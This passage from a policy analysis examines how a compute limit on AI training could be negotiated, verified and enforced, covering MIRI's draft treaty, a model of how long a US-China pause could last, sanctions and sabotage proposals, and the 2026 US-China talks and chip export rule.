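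To keep the same systems out of reach, the coalition would have to keep lowering both the training limit and the size of cluster that anyone may own without telling inspectors. The initial cluster limit of sixteen H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. After three annual cuts, each to a third of the previous limit, it would be about six-tenths of one H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would equal about two to six home computers. The treaty would then be regulating households as well as the few giant companies it began with.

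The ban on research is meant to prevent this. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limit working for decades. If the ban succeeded, the thresholds could stay roughly where they were. But the state would have accepted a second large demand to keep the first from growing, and inspectors would find a small research team harder to detect than a data centre.

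Falling thresholds also make it hard to assure the target that no further demands will follow. A coercer could promise never to lower the threshold, but the limit would then gradually lose its effect, much as the main restrictions on Iran were due to expire under the 2015 deal. If the coercer keeps the right to lower it, it can't honestly call this its last demand. It might help if the two sides agreed at the start on the tests that would justify a cut and the largest cut allowed in any year. The target would still give up a great deal, but it could judge the whole series of demands before accepting the first.

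Barnett thinks governments may lose the chance to impose any such limit. Chips could spread too widely to trace, algorithms could make small clusters dangerous, or a company could release a model that nobody can recall. A government can later reverse its refusal of inspections, but a discovery or a published model is almost impossible to take back. Since nobody knows when the chance will be lost, he recommends acting early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to monitor data centres. He considers these steps fairly cheap and says they would not commit anyone to a halt.

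The argument is strongest for chip records, which are much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct later. It doesn't establish how soon the window will close, and the wide range of estimates for algorithmic progress suggests that nobody knows. A target may also disagree that the early steps are harmless. Barnett writes that steering or slowing AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, so a suspicious government could see a register of its chips as preparation for the next demand. He also co-wrote MIRI's draft, so his paper is not independent support for it.

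### The shrinking time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how long an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development could last. In the model, one country is six months ahead of the other, and both stop trying to make AI more capable. They keep building data centres, however, and their computing power doubles every six months.

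If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because the follower had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer. If it resumed after a year of pause, the gap in ability would be the same, but it would have four times as much computing power and could close the gap in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The catch-up time is how long the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

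Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his invented units, each gets 2.5 from a pause that both observe, before the cost of monitoring, and 1 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival catches it in time, it ends up in the race and gets 1. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2, which is no more than the 2.5 from complying when q is at least about 0.32.

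Keeping q at 0.32 takes more intensive monitoring as the response time shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 by avoiding the race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 is enough only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed would cost more than the agreement is worth.

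| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
| --- | --- |
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

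Safety research extends the agreement in the second row because it makes cooperation less dangerous. Gan assumes that this research cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, so each country has more to lose by cheating. Unlike the other dates in the table, 31.8 months is when the model stops applying, because a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ended.

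These dates are not forecasts, because Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control of AI. The table shows how easily the answer moves from nearly three years to never. When he replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario he borrows, in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, and the follower would know it.

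The direction of the main result is easier to trust. If chips accumulate during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement later can move faster. MIRI's draft would allow the council to cap chip production, though a cap would be an additional demand. If it kept each country's stock constant, chip accumulation would no longer shorten catch-up time in the model, although better algorithms still could.

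A 32% chance of detection would also do little to reassure someone who thinks one successful violation could kill everyone. About two in three attempts would still succeed, and the agreement would hold only because neither side thought cheating was worth the risk. To cut a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

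Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider that danger the main obstacle to arms control, and including it would probably bring the dates forward. In Gan's model, both countries also prefer a shared pause to a race. A government that would rather race has no reason to accept inspectors unless someone can make refusal worse than acceptance.

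## Who could enforce a compute limit, and against whom

One proposal would have the United States and China jointly pressure any state that refused a compute limit. Another would have a coalition of smaller countries do this, and a third relies on rivals threatening to wreck each other's AI projects.

### Sanctions, trade penalties and sabotage

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring nearly every other state into MIRI's draft treaty. The coalition would offer members security and access to computing for permitted uses, and would restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a state still pursued superintelligence, the coalition would begin with sanctions, visa bans and similar pressure. Article XII of the draft allows targeted cyber operations and military action against that state's project as a last resort. A state acting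 under the article must say publicly what would make it stop, and may not use the treaty as a pretext for taking territory or replacing a government.

These conditions follow George's advice closely, because they give the target exact terms and some assurance about the coalition's aims. But the target has to believe that assurance, and it may remember that NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, which had a mandate to protect civilians, led to Qaddafi's death.

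The lower steps are also slow. Successful sanctions have lasted more than four years on average, whereas 1,000 H100s could finish a run above the draft's limit in about 12 days. Sanctions might discourage a government from building the data centre, but once a hidden run had started, the coalition would probably have to choose between using force and letting it finish.

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a plan for governments that do not want to wait for the two leaders. Middle powers, such as Canada, Germany and Japan, have large economies but little chance of building superintelligence first. Under the plan, they would make an agreement among themselves and impose escalating trade penalties on states that refused to join, including superpowers.

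The plan's success would depend on how much of the superpower's trade the members account for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superpower values its AI programme at 10 and would lose 15 if all its foreign trade stopped. Members that account for a fifth of that trade could impose a loss of only 3, even if the superpower found no substitutes. They would need to account for more than two-thirds of it to make giving up the programme the better choice. The first countries to join would therefore face retaliation while their penalties were still too weak to work. Starting with mild penalties would reduce this danger, but each country would still have a reason to let others go first.

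A few middle powers have more leverage than their share of trade suggests. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. These countries could slow the growth of a superpower's computing power by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines and the memory, but the superpower would keep the chips it already had.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a major power to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use it to dominate the world. The sabotage might start with covert interference and could go as far as an attack on data centres. If every government foresees this, each should be deterred from seeking dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

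The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, and so needs to know roughly how far along it is. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack can still retaliate from its submarines, so it doesn't need to know in advance when the attack will come. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that governments could agree on how much progress should trigger sabotage, tell when a rival is approaching that point, or set the rival back for long.

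A large prize makes these weaknesses worse. If a government expects to gain 100 from succeeding and lose 20 from being sabotaged, the threat of sabotage deters it only if sabotage has at least a five in six chance of working. Governments could also attack a harmless project by mistake. If the chance of a false alarm is 5% each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%.

Defenders of the idea reply that a leading AI project is too big to hide well, that deterrence has never required certainty, and that the alternatives are worse. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) quote Hendrycks and a co-author as claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is right, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But researchers' estimates of how likely an attack would be vary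 widely, and Patell and Guest place those of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

Even successful sabotage would not get inspectors into a data centre. The bombing of Iran, similarly, wrecked the known enrichment plants but left the IAEA unable to account for the uranium. The threat of sabotage might support a verified limit by making a secret project look less promising. But a government that carried out the threat would probably lose whatever inspections it had.

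### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China began discussing AI risks more formally in 2026, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on computation. In September, after Xi Jinping's talks with Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

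Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports that he put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open American AI up to China.

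On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue, saying he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they would keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In the same interview, he said American companies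 needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", but at the same press conference he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." The announcement was a change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

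The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might help the two sides agree on which systems are dangerous. But nothing they have announced requires either government to count its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run.

China has shown no more interest in slowing down than the United States has. Trump's statement about China's position is second-hand, but Xi's published remarks at the two summits call for safety and human control without offering to slow development. The Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964, when it was well behind, and China, which is also behind, has a similar reason to be wary of a freeze now. The United States has a different reason to be wary, since a limit would stop it from extending its lead.

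### The chip rule of 16 November

American export controls already keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. The best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can get, with a licence, is the H200. But Chinese companies could rent time on better chips in other countries' data centres. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using such remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

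The rule applies to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or owned by one, access to more than a set amount of computing power. An exporter who knows that advanced chips are going to such a centre needs an American licence. A data centre owner that installed chips for another purpose also needs permission to use them to serve a Chinese company above the limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that exporters are expected to keep records of how each centre checks its customers. The same controls cover companies from Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under American arms embargoes.

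The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speeds MIRI uses in its calculations, that many chips could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in its draft treaty in about 16 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the threshold and still rent enough computing power for a run that the treaty would ban. A compute limit would restrict what anyone could do with computing power, but the rule restricts who gets it and sets no ceiling for American companies.

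The United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. It may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of interfering in its trade with other countries and said the measures broke understandings between the two governments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

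### How the controls weaken an assurance

Suppose the United States later asked China to accept a compute limit because very large training runs endanger everyone. Chinese officials would have to decide whether Washington believed this or was using it as a more respectable justification for holding China back. The chip controls make the second interpretation easier to believe. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, said that the November rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

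A compute limit would also preserve much of that advantage, at least at first. If both countries stopped large training runs on the same day, the United States would still have better models and more advanced chips. To assure the other country that the limit was only about safety, the United States would have to explain why the chip controls should continue under it.

If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, an offer to remove them can't serve as a reward. Suppose the controls harm China by 6 units, and Chinese officials think there is a 90% chance that they will continue if China refuses a limit and an 80% chance if it accepts. Accepting then reduces the expected harm by only 0.6 units. If the United States could convince the officials that the chance would be 20% if China accepted, accepting would reduce the expected harm by 4.2 units.

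Washington would hesitate to lift the controls, because China could use the chips for a secret training run. Inspections would reduce that danger. If China let inspectors into a data centre, the United States could allow it to buy more chips for that centre, and the inspectors would check where the chips went and how the operator used them. Easing the controls in this way would give China a reason to accept verification. Many people in Congress would still oppose giving a rival more computing power.

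The inducement will also lose value if China can make good enough chips itself. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Trump said on 20 November that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves." Domestic production would also make chips harder to track, because more of the supply would come from factories that only the Chinese government controls.

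Someone who wants a compute limit still has good reasons to support the export controls. A treaty would need such controls against states outside it, and the records that data centres must now keep about their customers could help inspectors. A longer American lead might also make it easier for Washington to slow down. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Dropping the controls before China had agreed to anything would give up some of the leverage they provide.

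Washington could help by saying which controls a verified limit would replace and by making clear that the limit would bind American companies too. But such a promise might not be reliable. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, thinks the November rule resulted from a scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy. If he is right, China may be wrong to see the rule as part of a plan to keep it behind, but another scandal might also reverse a promise to lift the controls. Trump's party also lost control of both houses of Congress in November, and one analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks this has reduced his ability to keep his promises.

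### A shared danger, and the fear of cheating

Scher and colleagues give the strongest reason to think the two countries could agree anyway. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as they believe, winning the race would be no better than losing. They don't expect governments to accept the whole argument, but they say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that governments act against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. A government that thinks extinction unlikely might still want a halt because it fears mass unemployment, terrorism or war.

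Even a fairly low risk of catastrophe can be enough for a limit to make sense. Suppose two governments each value winning the race at 20, losing it at 0, a shared limit at 8, and a catastrophe at −100. If each has an even chance of winning, both should prefer the limit once they think the race carries more than about a 2% risk of catastrophe. A government with an 80% chance of winning should prefer it once it thinks the risk is above about 7%.

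A leading government must therefore believe the risk is higher before it accepts a limit, though in this example the threshold is still below the experts' 10%. If both governments believed the risk was 10%, they could treat the limit as ordinary arms control and spend their effort on monitoring. Their behaviour suggests that they think the risk is lower, or that they value winning more than the example assumes. They may also expect to notice the danger in time to stop.

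Others object that China would cheat. Even if China agreed that the danger was real, it might believe that its own secret project would be safe, or that the United States was running one. The Soviet Union maintained a huge biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. China's government could also keep a project secret by punishing anyone who talked, so MIRI's offer of asylum to whistleblowers might reveal less there than in the United States.

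Critics of China also point to Chinese companies that used foreign data centres to get around American chip controls. This is weaker evidence, because China never agreed to those controls, and a state may evade a rival's rules while keeping to a treaty that benefits it. But these companies did find gaps in a licensing system, and a verified limit would have to close similar gaps.

China also has reasons to be suspicious of the United States, which left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying with it. A secret American AI project would also start from a more advanced position than a Chinese one. If both governments expect cheating, each needs enough monitoring to protect itself. Pressuring China to sign would not give the United States that protection, and might make China less willing to let inspectors in.

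### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest consider a case in which the United States did not accept a limit and seemed likely to build very powerful AI first. Rivals might fear that the AI would let it threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", and attack before it could do so. They want the United States to consider a strategy of restraint, which means convincing rivals that it would not trample them even if it could.

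The United States may not need to convince its rivals completely. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 30 in a war to prevent this. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any country enough power to trample it, an 80% chance that the United States would get that power if so, and a 90% chance that the United States would then use it. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 100, or 36. This is more than the 30 it would lose in a war, so it attacks. If American promises reduce the chance that the United States would use its power from 90% to 70%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 28 and the rival waits.

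The United States could make its intentions more believable by publicly committing to respect other countries' sovereignty. It would lose some of its reputation if it broke that commitment, and Cebul and colleagues' experiment suggests that a record of restraint helps. Other measures Patell and Guest consider include writing respect for sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI systems behave, and changing who may use the most powerful systems and how. They also discuss more speculative technology that would make it difficult or impossible to violate another country's sovereignty.

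Patell and Guest identify two serious problems with such promises. AI might make the United States so powerful that a damaged reputation would no longer matter to it. American intentions might also change, either because a new president took office or because the same president found the new power tempting. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They think that when a rival is certain the United States will get decisive power, it is difficult for the United States to make a promise of restraint credible without technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work.

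American companies complicate the promise further. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. An assurance from the White House would therefore have to cover what private companies could build for the government.

Restraint addresses the fear that one country will dominate the others, but not MIRI's fear that nobody will be able to control the system, because even a government with peaceful intentions could lose control of it. A verified limit could help with both, since the United States cannot use a system it has not built, but only if the limit applies to the United States. If the United States tried to make China stop while American companies continued, China would have to rely entirely on American restraint, in circumstances where Patell and Guest think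 that restraint is least believable.

### Who could make whom comply

The table applies George and Simons's four most important conditions to three pairings of coercer and target. It also shows whether computation is a core interest of the target, because that affects how much the target would have to give up to comply.

| Condition | United States against China | Both against a smaller holdout | Middle powers against a superpower |
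| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation is a core interest of the target | Yes | Depends on the holdout | Yes |
| Target thinks the coercer cares more | Unlikely | Plausible if the leaders limit themselves too | Possible, but hard to prove |
| Target feels that time is short | Unlikely without an ultimatum | Possible | Unlikely |
| Target fears escalation | Yes, but so does the coercer | Usually | Not much |
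| Terms of settlement are clear | Not yet | Could be | Could be |

China has few reasons to think that the United States cares more about stopping large training runs than China does about continuing them. The United States has not stopped its own runs, and Trump has said that the winner of the AI race wins everything. China's leaders also seem to regard advanced computing as vital, judging by their effort to make chips at home instead of relying on American ones. The United States could change Chinese beliefs by pausing its own runs first, but that would use up its lead.

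An American deadline would create urgency, though it might also push China to finish its project sooner. China would certainly fear a war with the United States, but it knows that the United States fears one too, so a threat to attack Chinese data centres is hard to believe. China can also answer trade sanctions by withholding minerals. The terms of a limit are unclear because the two governments have not discussed a threshold, and because the limit would probably have to become stricter as algorithms improved.

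China would face the same difficulties if it tried to impose a limit on the United States. It could threaten American supplies of rare earths, but it has no better way than the United States does to show that it cares more. The United States would have a lead to protect, and Trump has presented that lead as a national achievement.

A coalition of the United States and China would be in a much stronger position against a smaller state. If both had stopped their own projects, the smaller state would have good evidence that they considered the danger serious. It also could not easily turn to one of them for chips or for protection against the other, the way Iran has turned to China and Russia for diplomatic support.

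How much the holdout would resist depends on what it wants from computation. Most countries have no plans to train a leading model and could accept the limit if they kept access to existing AI. The United Arab Emirates has invested heavily in data centres and would have more to lose. A government that feared a stronger neighbour might see advanced AI as its best chance of survival, much as South Africa's leaders saw the bomb. If the holdout also had nuclear weapons, the coalition would struggle to make a military threat believable, just as the United States would against China.

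The coalition would have some time to offer inducements before it set a deadline. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up after the United States and China paused. The coalition could also state its terms by pointing to the rules it was following itself. But under MIRI's draft, only the two leaders could veto later changes, so the holdout might reasonably fear that they would tighten the limit to suit themselves. A seat on the council would protect it better.

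All of this depends on the coalition staying together. If the United States and China fell out over Taiwan, for instance, one of them might be willing to sell chips to the holdout again.

Middle powers can more plausibly claim to care more than the superpower does, because they are unlikely to win the race and would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the winner. But the superpower might doubt that they would keep up severe trade penalties for long, since many of them depend on it for trade or military protection. Penalties that rose over a few years would show their determination more clearly, but would also give the superpower time to find other suppliers.

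Trump has also made such pressure harder to apply by saying that he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. Foreign governments could seize or switch off chips on their own territory, but not those in the United States.

The larger problem for middle powers is that each superpower cares about its position relative to the other. If a coalition of middle powers persuaded the United States to stop but failed with China, American leaders would see the limit as an advantage for China, and Chinese leaders would object in the same way if only China stopped. Even perfectly clear terms could therefore be unacceptable to either government alone. The coalition would have to press both at once, with enough trade behind it to hurt the world's two largest economies. It might do better to use that pressure to bring the United States and China into an agreement with each other, which would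 give each its rival's restraint as well as relief from the penalties.
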